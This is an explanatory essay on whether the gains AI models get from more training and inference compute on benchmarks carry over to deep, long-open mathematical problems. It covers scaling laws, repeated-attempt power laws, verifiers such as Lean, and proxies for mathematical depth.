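# Does compute scaling carry over from benchmark problems to conceptually deep ones?

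## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

In artificial intelligence, compute means the amount of calculation used to build or run a system. Systems given more compute tend to score higher on tests, and the gain is often regular enough to predict. Most of those tests use problems that a qualified person can finish within minutes or hours. Researchers disagree on whether the gains are as regular for problems that take experts months or decades, and on how much compute solving them would take.

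Mathematics shows the difference between benchmark problems and deep ones. Competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students, spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt (reposted in Willison, 2025). *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a Google DeepMind paper by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), notes that Olympiad solutions usually fill a few pages and need only standard theorems from the school curriculum. Research papers often run to dozens of pages and draw on a vast literature. Some conjectures take decades to settle. In 1946 Paul Erdős made one about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture stood for eighty years, until OpenAI announced on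 20 May 2026 that an internal model had found a counterexample (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

A problem that has been open for eighty years has not necessarily had eighty years of work. Mathematicians leave problems alone for long stretches, and some may stay open mainly because few people try them. Feng and colleagues report that most of the Erdős problems their system settled were quite elementary, despite having been open for several decades. One, which dates from 1980, was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for the Chinese Olympiad team. A better measure than years open is the research-hour equivalent, the hours of expert work that a problem would take. This still doesn't capture conceptual depth, meaning how far a solution lies from known ideas and techniques, since a routine calculation can also take a thousand hours.

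This matters to forecasters because they extrapolate trends. METR, a research organisation, compares AI systems with skilled people on tasks of known length. It reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that people now extrapolate the trend in time horizons from tasks of a few hours to tasks of a day, a week or a year. This treats a year-long problem as a longer version of an hour-long one. If that is wrong, the forecast will predict success too early. Forecasts can just as easily be too late. In an example from 2026, skilled forecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, would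 be solved by the end of the year. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* cited that figure after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced, on 20 November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, that he had found with the company's model Claude.

### Training compute and inference compute

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training compute is the computation used to set those parameters, which is done once, before anyone uses the model. Much of it goes into learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Some goes into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward whenever an automatic check accepts its answer. According to *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned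 from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses on one problem. It can vary while the model's parameters stay fixed. Researchers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of text (a short word, or part of a longer one) that a model reads and writes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures it by the number of tokens generated or reasoning paths explored. Token counts are reasonable for comparing runs of one model but poor for comparing different models, because a larger model generally does more computation per token.

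A user can spend inference compute in three ways, and often combines them.

In longer reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so later steps can build on or correct earlier ones. OpenAI's Olympiad team, in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, attributed its breakthrough to extending this process from seconds to hours. The extra length does not always help. Early errors can carry through everything that follows, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also lists "overthinking" as a result of excessive depth.

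With repeated attempts, a model starts afresh each time, and a rule then picks an answer. An early example is Minerva, a mathematical language model from 2022. According to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), its score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when its developers sampled many solutions and took the most common answer. The gain flattened before 100 samples. Voting works only on problems where the right answer is already the model's most frequent one, so it misses a correct solution that appears once in a thousand tries.

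Using many agents means having several copies of a model share the work, each able to act in steps and use tools. Feng and colleagues built a small version called Aletheia, in which one agent generates a solution, another looks for faults, and a third revises. This repeats until the checking agent approves or the attempts run out. According to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, OpenAI used around 10,000 agents to produce its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

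The way compute is spent affects the result even when the total is the same. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates serial scaling, where one deep attempt gets the whole budget, from parallel scaling, where many shallower attempts share it, and finds that different tasks respond to different allocations. The study also raised token budgets to between ten and a thousand times the published defaults, since a model may fail a task only because it ran out of budget. A failure on a hard problem therefore doesn't show a limit of ability until that explanation has been ruled out.

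### Benchmarks, curves and checkers

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a resource, such as compute, to a measured result, such as the error rate on a benchmark. A common form is a power law, *E* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *E* is the error, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from data. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If *b* were 0.1, a tenfold increase would remove about a fifth of it, and halving the error would take roughly a thousandfold increase. Despite its name, a scaling law summarises only the range and the kind of problem that researchers measured.

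*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the scaling laws for training as well understood and calls scaling at inference the new frontier. A scaling curve appears only when the benchmark's difficulty suits the model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that extra compute adds little on tasks that are too easy, while on tasks that are uniformly too hard, correct solutions hardly ever turn up and the line stays flat. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise says that the benefit is greatest when a model is competent but not yet near its ceiling, and that a model that is too weak repeats its failures. On problems that have resisted experts for decades, a flat line at zero could therefore mean either that compute is useless or that nobody has yet used enough of it to reach the first success.

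The ambiguity shows up in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When *p* is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. When *p* is one in a million, a 50% chance takes about 690,000 attempts, and a researcher who stopped at a thousand would almost certainly have seen no successes. When *p* is zero, no number of attempts helps. A model's attempts are not independent in practice, because they tend to fail for the same reasons, so the formula usually overstates the benefit of repeated attempts.

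A high pass@k is also of little use unless something can pick out the correct answer from the attempts. A verifier is anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a test suite for software, a proof checker, or an expert with time to read. The strictest verifier in mathematics is Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small core program, the kernel, applies basic logical axioms and checks for gaps. Alpöge's proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could read.

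Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim correctly states the famous problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained this limit when the proof appeared. Reviewers checked the statement separately. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and on 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof.

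### Three answers

One view is that scaling carries over. Epoch AI holds that once a task begins to show real progress with scaling, performance tends to keep improving predictably. In its 2025 report, it added that autonomously proving substantial new theorems was among the tasks that had not yet improved much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made a stronger claim after the Riemann hypothesis was proved. He said the methods should generalise to anything that one can definitely test, in remarks Zvi quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

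**Scaling carries over at a steeply rising price.** Ord examined what a model's work costs per hour of the human labour it replaces, and found "moderate evidence", in data up to late 2025, that this hourly cost rises exponentially as the tasks leading models can do get longer. If so, models may be able to solve very long problems well before anyone can afford to have them do so routinely.

**Deep problems need something that compute does not supply.** The mathematician Timothy Gowers holds a mild form of this view (Gowers (2026), *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). He guesses that language models do best when a problem can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily novel ones, until one works, and that humans remain better "for the moment" at conceptual arguments that come from digging deeper into a problem. He wrote this in August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, and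 expected his description to become outdated quickly.

These positions are closer than they look, and they disagree on fairly specific points. Ord's claim requires AI cost to grow faster than the hours a task takes a human. Higher costs on longer tasks are not enough to support it, since a human engineer also costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes Ord's claim, and finds that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each model's time horizon has not increased across successive leading models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so a price that is prohibitive at first may not stay so. Gowers's guess is about the kind of search that leads to a solution. If enough attempts, or long enough ones, can produce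 a conceptual argument, then his distinction becomes one of price, and he and Ord are describing the same cost curve.

### Two questions that sound like one

"Does more compute help on deep problems?" can mean either whether a model that fails today would succeed with a hundred times the inference compute, or whether later models, trained with more compute, will succeed where this one fails. The answers can differ, because one model may stop improving however long it runs, while the next may start out better and improve further.

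Feng and colleagues tested the version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad on 30 Olympiad-style problems at increasing levels of inference compute. The model attempted each problem once per level, without tools, and human experts graded the results. Accuracy rose substantially over several orders of magnitude of compute and then levelled off. It followed a similar curve on an internal set of PhD-level exercises but levelled off much lower, and the team concluded that inference scaling alone would not be enough for research mathematics. After further training, the January 2026 model matched the earlier Olympiad scores with about a hundredth of the inference compute.

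That hundredfold reduction does not isolate the effect of training compute, because the team also introduced what they call novel technical improvements and did not separate the two effects. The PhD-level exercises were also not open problems. Still, the result shows why we can infer little about the next model from one model's plateau.

If extra inference compute works on deep problems, a laboratory that wants one solved can buy more of it now. If only better-trained successors help, the laboratory does better to wait, and forecasts should depend on the pace of training rather than on how much anyone spends on a single problem. In the most famous case, a version of Claude tried more than 600 lines of attack on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026 and failed, as Live Science reported. In November, Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with an internal version. The human partner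 and the approach had changed in between, and perhaps the model had too, so the two attempts cannot show how much of the difference came from longer thinking and how much from training.

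## What do scaling laws measured on benchmarks establish?

The best-known scaling laws predict from training compute how well a model guesses the next token of a text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 3, in natural logarithms, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%.

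### The laws for training

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's shape (its depth or width) made little difference within a wide range. The exponents are small. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives them as 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5% and doubling the data by about 6%.

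In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law. Their version, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it, reads

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters stand for constants that researchers estimate from data. *E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) identifies it with the entropy of the text. The *N* term is the error that comes from having a model of limited size, and the *D* term is the error that comes from limited training data. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Kaplan's team had recommended very large models trained on relatively little text,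 while Hoffmann's put more of the budget into data. Their figures are not directly comparable, since *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's team left out the parameters that encode vocabulary and token positions, and Hoffmann's team counted them.

Scaling laws are empirical regularities with no agreed explanation. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law. Zhao adds that the slope differs between experimental regimes, and therefore treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

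*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) attempts to explain the scaling exponent using two properties of the training text. The exponent γ describes how fast uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model sees more of the preceding text, and β describes how fast the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance between them. When data is the bottleneck, the theory predicts that loss falls with the amount of data at an exponent of γ/(2β). Small models trained on Wikipedia text matched this prediction without any further fitting. If the theory is right, training the same kind of model on a different body of text would give a different exponent.

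Low loss on text also does not by itself show that a model can solve problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did connect the two, by fitting a power law between training compute and the average logarithm of the model's pass rate on programming problems. Because zero has no logarithm, this measure cannot include problems that no model has yet solved, which are the ones at issue here.

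### Ord's scaling paradox

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with a chart of its accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with both training compute and inference compute. The compute axis was logarithmic, as Toby Ord pointed out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by about the same factor. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points, going from 50% to 80% takes a hundred times the compute, and going from 50% to 95% takes a thousand times. Ord remarks that when a method needs exponentially more resources for linear gains, computer scientists normally take this as a sign that it is close to brute force, which means trying every possible solution in turn.

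Ord makes a related point about Kaplan's charts, where both axes are logarithmic. The exponent for compute was 0.050, or one twentieth, so halving the loss requires doubling the compute twenty times, an increase of about a millionfold. On the chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 over six orders of magnitude of compute. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. In his account, this shrinks the constant in front of the law but leaves the exponent unchanged, so halving the loss still takes about a million times as much compute.

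How poor the return on compute looks depends on the unit. A millionfold increase in compute that halves the loss from 6 to 3 raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right token from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 20. Ord also observes that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and takes this to mean that scaling is even worse than a power law. The constant *E* would produce the same bend, because the total loss levels off at *E* as the other two terms shrink, even if the part that training can still remove keeps falling as a power law. Accuracy on a contest has a similar limit at the top, since it cannot rise above 100%.

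Ord doesn't conclude that scaling is a mistake, because laboratories had a lot of room to increase their spending and the value of a more capable system may grow much faster than its score. The paradox still matters for reading charts, since a steady line on a logarithmic axis is compatible with compute requirements that multiply at every step. Such a line shows how much compute a higher score takes on one fixed set of problems, but not how that amount grows as the problems get longer.

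### More attempts and harder problems

Inference compute has its own scaling laws. Brown and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in several sets of mathematics and programming tasks, and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. It usually rose smoothly as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000 on the MATH benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bugs in public software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

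The team modelled coverage *c* after *k* attempts as *c* ≈ exp(*ak*<sup>*b*</sup>). The fitted *a* and *b* were both negative, so modelled coverage approaches 100% as *k* grows. They describe the fit as less exact than those of the scaling laws for training, and it was worst on a set of competition problems written in Lean. The gains also depend on a verifier. On MATH, when the team chose answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

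These gains shrink as tasks get harder. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research compared four conventional models and five trained to reason at greater length. The eight kinds of task included contest mathematics, graduate-level science questions, calendar planning, mazes and two classic hard problems of computer science. The team ran most tests five times, and on two of the tasks it gave GPT-4o, a conventional model, up to 256 parallel attempts with a perfect verifier.

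One of those two tasks was the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of points. On 100 easy instances, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 95%, almost level with the reasoning model o1. On 100 hard instances, the extra attempts brought no significant improvement. The two sets differ only in the number of points, so a curve fitted to the easy instances would have given badly wrong predictions for the hard ones. On the 2025 AIME problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is the pattern Ord described. GPT-4o and o1 are old models now, and a newer one would probably do better on both sets. The gains would then disappear at a different level of difficulty, but the study gives no reason to think that they would never disappear.

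The same study found that models reasoned for longer on harder calendar planning problems, and their accuracy held up fairly well as the constraints tightened. On the travelling salesman problem, the number of tokens stopped growing after about the sixth level of difficulty, while accuracy fell quickly. Longer answers were not reliably better. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had average accuracies within three percentage points of each other, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

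In September 2026, Laber, Shafi and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, reported in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested five open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four simple tasks whose size they could set exactly: adding *n* numbers, checking whether *n* brackets match, deciding whether a string of *n* digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and looking up one item in a list of *n*. The sizes ran from 2 to 500, with 100 random instances of each. For a given model, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with *n*, as exp(−*n*/ν), towards a floor that in some cases reflected guessing. The constant ν is a rough measure of the largest instance the model can usually handle.

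In the addition task, the manageable size ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and about 364 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the parameters multiplied it by about 1.6. The larger models did not clearly use fewer tokens to reach a correct answer.

If every step carried the same small chance of an uncorrected error, the decline would be exponential, because each added step would reduce the chance of finishing without such an error by the same factor. For the addition task, the fitted scales would then correspond to an error rate per number of about 4% in the smallest model and 0.3% in the largest. Laber and colleagues do not claim that this is the mechanism, and they suggest other possible reasons for the limits they found, such as a need for reasoning longer than any in the training data.

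In this experiment, hardness means instance size, and each of the four tasks can be solved by a simple method that always works. The result is therefore evidence about problem length and provides almost no evidence about conceptual depth. It also comes from a single family of models, all trained on the outputs of one larger model, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

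On some tasks, accuracy falls as models reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to provoke this decline. One task gives the model a statement that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant statements about probabilities and a question about how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but between 85% and 90% right when it reasoned at length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

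In a second task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were by far the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted grades poorly. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In some runs they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In others they left the length uncontrolled, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The second method cannot show that length causes errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may reason for longer as it tries to resolve the contradiction. R1's drop from 70% to 30% appeared only under this second method. On logic-grid puzzles, the fall was stronger and more consistent when length was uncontrolled.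 Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting questions is better evidence that length causes errors, because it appeared under both methods.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. A curve fitted to those benchmarks would therefore not have predicted the decline. In one variant of the counting task, the team disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. For example, they described the birthday paradox for the people in a room and then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the puzzle and applied its well-known solution to a question that didn't need it. This variant is especially relevant to research problems, because further reasoning along a familiar but wrong line uses compute without getting closer to the answer. These small, artificial tasks cannot show how often this happens on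 open problems.

### Why a law fitted on one problem set can fail on another

The failure on the hard travelling salesman instances has a cause that extends beyond that task. A short derivation shows why the law for repeated attempts depends on the problems as well as the model.

If each try at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. But the average failure rate across a benchmark often falls far more slowly, as a power of *k*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) try to explain this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*.

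Their answer is that *p* varies from problem to problem. A convenient way to describe the variation is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and gives each value of *p* between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to *p*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>. When *a* is small, many problems have a success chance very close to zero. To find the average failure after *k* tries, one multiplies this weight by (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and adds up over all values of *p*. The multiplication simply raises the second exponent by *k*, so the sum has an exact form:

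average failure = B(*a*, *b* + *k*) / B(*a*, *b*)

Here B is the beta function, which makes the weights add up to one. For large *k* the ratio is close to a constant times *k*<sup>−*a*</sup>. The easy problems are solved quickly, leaving those with success chances too small for the number of tries so far. Because some of these always remain, the average declines slowly, even though the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially.

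Halving a quantity that falls as *k*<sup>−*a*</sup> requires multiplying *k* by 2<sup>1/*a*</sup>, which is 4 when *a* = 0.5 and 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, when *a* = 0.05.

The two cases can look identical at the start. Consider two imaginary problem sets, A with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, and B with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.1. In both, the model solves a third of the problems on its first try. The formula gives the following shares of unsolved problems:

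| Tries per problem | Unsolved in set A | Unsolved in set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 100 | 9% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 33% |

About one problem in a thousand in set A has a success chance below one in a million, compared with about a third of the problems in set B. A researcher who measured the curve on A and used it to estimate the compute needed for B would be wrong by several orders of magnitude, even though the same model has the same first-try score on both sets.

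Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this does not depend on the Beta distribution. Average failure follows a power law with exponent *a* when the density of success chances near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*<sup>*a*−1</sup>, and, under mild conditions, only when it does. The rest of the distribution does not affect the exponent. If every problem in a set had a success chance of at least 1%, average failure would fall exponentially instead. They also checked the argument against Brown and colleagues' data from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Failure fell exponentially on individual problems and as a power law on average, and the distribution of success chances had the required shape near zero.

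Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmarks often have this shape partly because benchmark builders choose problems with a spread of difficulty and avoid those that are far too easy or far too hard. They add that researchers may be more inclined to report clean power laws. Nobody chose the open problems of mathematics to give a smooth spread of difficulty for a language model, so there is no particular reason to expect the same exponent there, or a power law at all.

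In Brown and colleagues' results, the Pythia models that improved so much on MATH solved none of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The team suspects that these models had seen too little code in training, a weakness that their MATH results would not have revealed.

The tail of the distribution is also the hardest part to measure, because success rates far too low for the number of attempts all look like zero. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a distribution to the measurable success rates and using the number of problems with no successes to estimate how much of the distribution lies below them. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method was as accurate as the usual one with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. However, it assumes that the tail follows the fitted curve. If a model cannot solve some problems at all, the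 average failure rate stops falling once only those are left, and it may not be possible to tell from the earlier part of the curve where that happens.

Open problems also differ from benchmark problems because they are the ones left after people have solved the rest. If a model has tried every problem in a large set *m* times, the formula implies that halving the number still unsolved takes roughly *m*(2<sup>1/*a*</sup> − 1) more tries at each. At *a* = 0.5 that is three times as many tries as the model has already made, and at *a* = 0.05 it is about a million times as many. This calculation assumes that the earlier failures were the model's own, and a problem that mathematicians could not solve may be well suited to a machine. But where people and models find the same problems difficult, a set of old open problems will have more problems with a near-zero chance of success than any benchmark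 has, and a benchmark curve will overestimate the model's success on them.

All of this applies to independent attempts. It does not directly describe a model that reasons for longer, learns from its earlier failures or divides the work among agents, because each can change the chance of success as the work proceeds.

### Training can change the exponent

So far the success chances have been fixed, but further training changes them. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies how, using a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. Each problem has a hidden difficulty, which determines how widely its possible answers scatter. The trained system has an error of its own on top of that, and the error shrinks as the number of training examples *N* grows. After *k* tries, average failure is approximately

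*P*·*k*<sup>−β</sup> + *P<sub>N</sub>*·*k*<sup>−γ(*N*)</sup>

The exponent β (unrelated to the β in the training laws) depends only on the problems, so training cannot change it. The exponent γ(*N*) depends on the system's error and rises as that error falls. When *k* is large, the term with the smaller exponent dominates. A poorly trained system therefore gains little from extra attempts, because many problems that are not intrinsically hard are still hard for it. As training proceeds, the curve steepens until its exponent reaches β. Levi concludes that a compute budget should go into training while the exponent is still rising, and into more attempts once it has levelled off.

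He tested the pattern in simulations, on a set of images that people sometimes label differently, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For GSM8K, he trained a small language model on between 10 and 6,309 solutions written by a larger one. The exponent rose with the number of examples and then flattened, as the theory predicts. This is thin evidence for the question here, because the theory describes a linear model with a single numerical output and the language model was tiny.

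Brown and colleagues' data suggest instead that a better model needs fewer attempts by a constant factor, while the exponent stays the same. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the curves for models of different sizes from the same family had nearly the same shape but were shifted sideways. The two findings may be compatible, because Brown compared models of different sizes and Levi varied the amount of training data. Brown's models may also have been past the point where the exponent stops rising.

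For hard problems, there is a large difference between shifting the curve and raising its exponent. On a set with *a* = 0.05, halving the unsolved share takes about a million times as many tries. If a better model only shifts the curve by a factor of 100, it reaches every target with a hundredth of the tries, but each further halving still takes about a million times as many. If training instead raises the exponent to 0.1, each halving takes only about a thousand times as many.

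Levi's theory treats problem difficulty as fixed, but he acknowledges that for complex reasoning a stronger model may in effect simplify the task, which would raise the ceiling β. He expects the level at which the exponent settles to depend on the model's design, and leaves open how much it varies. An exponent measured today on one model and one benchmark could therefore underestimate how well the next model will do and overestimate performance on harder problems.

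## What makes a problem conceptually deep, and can depth be measured?

Mathematicians often call theorems deep but have no agreed definition of the word. The number theorist Daniel Shanks suggested that a deep theorem is one whose proof takes a lot of work, either because it is long, complicated or difficult, or because it draws on branches of mathematics not obviously related to the question. Arana (2014), in *On the Depth of Szemerédi’s Theorem*, objects that this definition groups together different properties. The differences matter for compute scaling because more compute helps with long routine work but may not help with proofs that are hard for other reasons.

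### Length, difficulty and depth

A problem is long if its solution takes many steps, even if all of them are routine. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method requires a million single-digit multiplications. At two seconds each, these would take a person about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks. No step needs insight, and a computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

A problem is difficult if few of the people who try it succeed. The hardest Olympiad questions are difficult in this sense, despite their short solutions. Most contestants know the techniques they need but fail to find the right combination in the time allowed.

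A problem is deep if solving it requires an idea that the people working on it don't yet have. Deep problems are rarely easy, because a missing idea usually makes a problem difficult. Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers comes close to an example of depth without difficulty. It uses topology, which has no apparent connection to primes, yet it is short, and Furstenberg found it as an undergraduate. Although his proof was far from the usual methods, the problem didn't require topology, since Euclid had proved the same theorem with simple arithmetic more than two thousand years earlier.

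In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes one of his best theorems, which took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The preliminaries would have filled hundreds more pages, mostly adapted mechanically from older papers. He writes that the hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to express.

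Depth may belong to proofs more than to problems. *Depth and Explanation in Mathematics* (2015) argues that one proof of a theorem can be deeper than another because it better explains why the theorem holds. A natural measure of an open problem's depth would be the depth of its shallowest proof, an option Arana mentions. But nobody can know this until someone solves the problem, and a shallower proof found later can lower the estimate.

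Depth also depends on what the solver already knows. In a mailing-list post, *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, Chow (2015) proposed defining depth relative to a particular theorem-prover. Bessis discovered that the most original concept of his career was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of algebra, and he thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance early on. So a problem that is deep for the specialists who work on it can be shallow for a model trained on the literature of both fields.

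### Proxies for depth

Since nobody can measure depth directly, researchers have to rely on things they can count or estimate.

Expert hours are a natural scale for comparing human work with a model's compute. The mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark of unsolved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* guessed how long the person best able to solve each problem would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and they generally warned that the guesses might be no better than noise. Even if the guesses were accurate, ranking problems by expert time would put the thousand-digit multiplication, at 14 weeks, above some of the open problems.

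The number of years a problem has been open is much easier to find, but it indicates little about how much work has been done or what kind of solution to expect. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, which concerns how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree of a given size, dates from 1962 and had a reputation as one of the most tantalising problems in its field. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved it with a "surprisingly short and elegant" argument that counts one collection of objects in two ways.

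Counting serious attempts comes closer to measuring effort. Epoch AI's contributors estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried their problems, and the estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. But fifty people who all start the same way have mostly tested one approach. This seems to have happened with Erdős problem #1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. According to commenters cited by Nature, the people who had tried it began by rephrasing it in terms of probability. A GPT model solved it in its original terms. A count of failed attempts would have made the problem look more resistant to new approaches than it was.

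Distance from known techniques most closely matches the definition of depth, but it can change. The mathematician G. H. Hardy called the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, deep because its proof used powerful methods from the theory of functions. Martin Davis (2015) noted in the same mailing-list discussion as Chow that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg later proved it without those methods. For an unsolved problem, this distance can only be predicted. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems whose solutions they thought would very probably contain important new ideas. They acknowledged that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need considerable time to tell whether a solution contains an important new idea or only such a change.

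One way to measure a solution's depth is by its fruitfulness, meaning how much later work it makes possible. By this measure, Szemerédi's theorem, which guarantees evenly spaced sequences inside any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers, is very deep. As Arana recounts, a key step in its proof became a central tool in graph theory and computer science, and the theorem itself helped Ben Green and Terence Tao prove a famous result about primes. That evidence took decades to accumulate. Fruitfulness also depends on what mathematicians care about, since the results on conic sections that filled nineteenth-century textbooks have lost much of their importance. A new idea in a proof that nobody can read would also score badly, at least until someone extracted it.

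Some benchmarks combine several proxies for depth. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four tiers of notability. For the lowest tier, a problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The highest tier is for results that a typical mathematician in any field would want to know about. These ratings measure importance more than depth, and they involve taste. Thomas Bloom, a member of the editorial board, says in his commentary that tastes differ widely even within the board. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed one problem because, in hindsight, it fell below the minimum standard.

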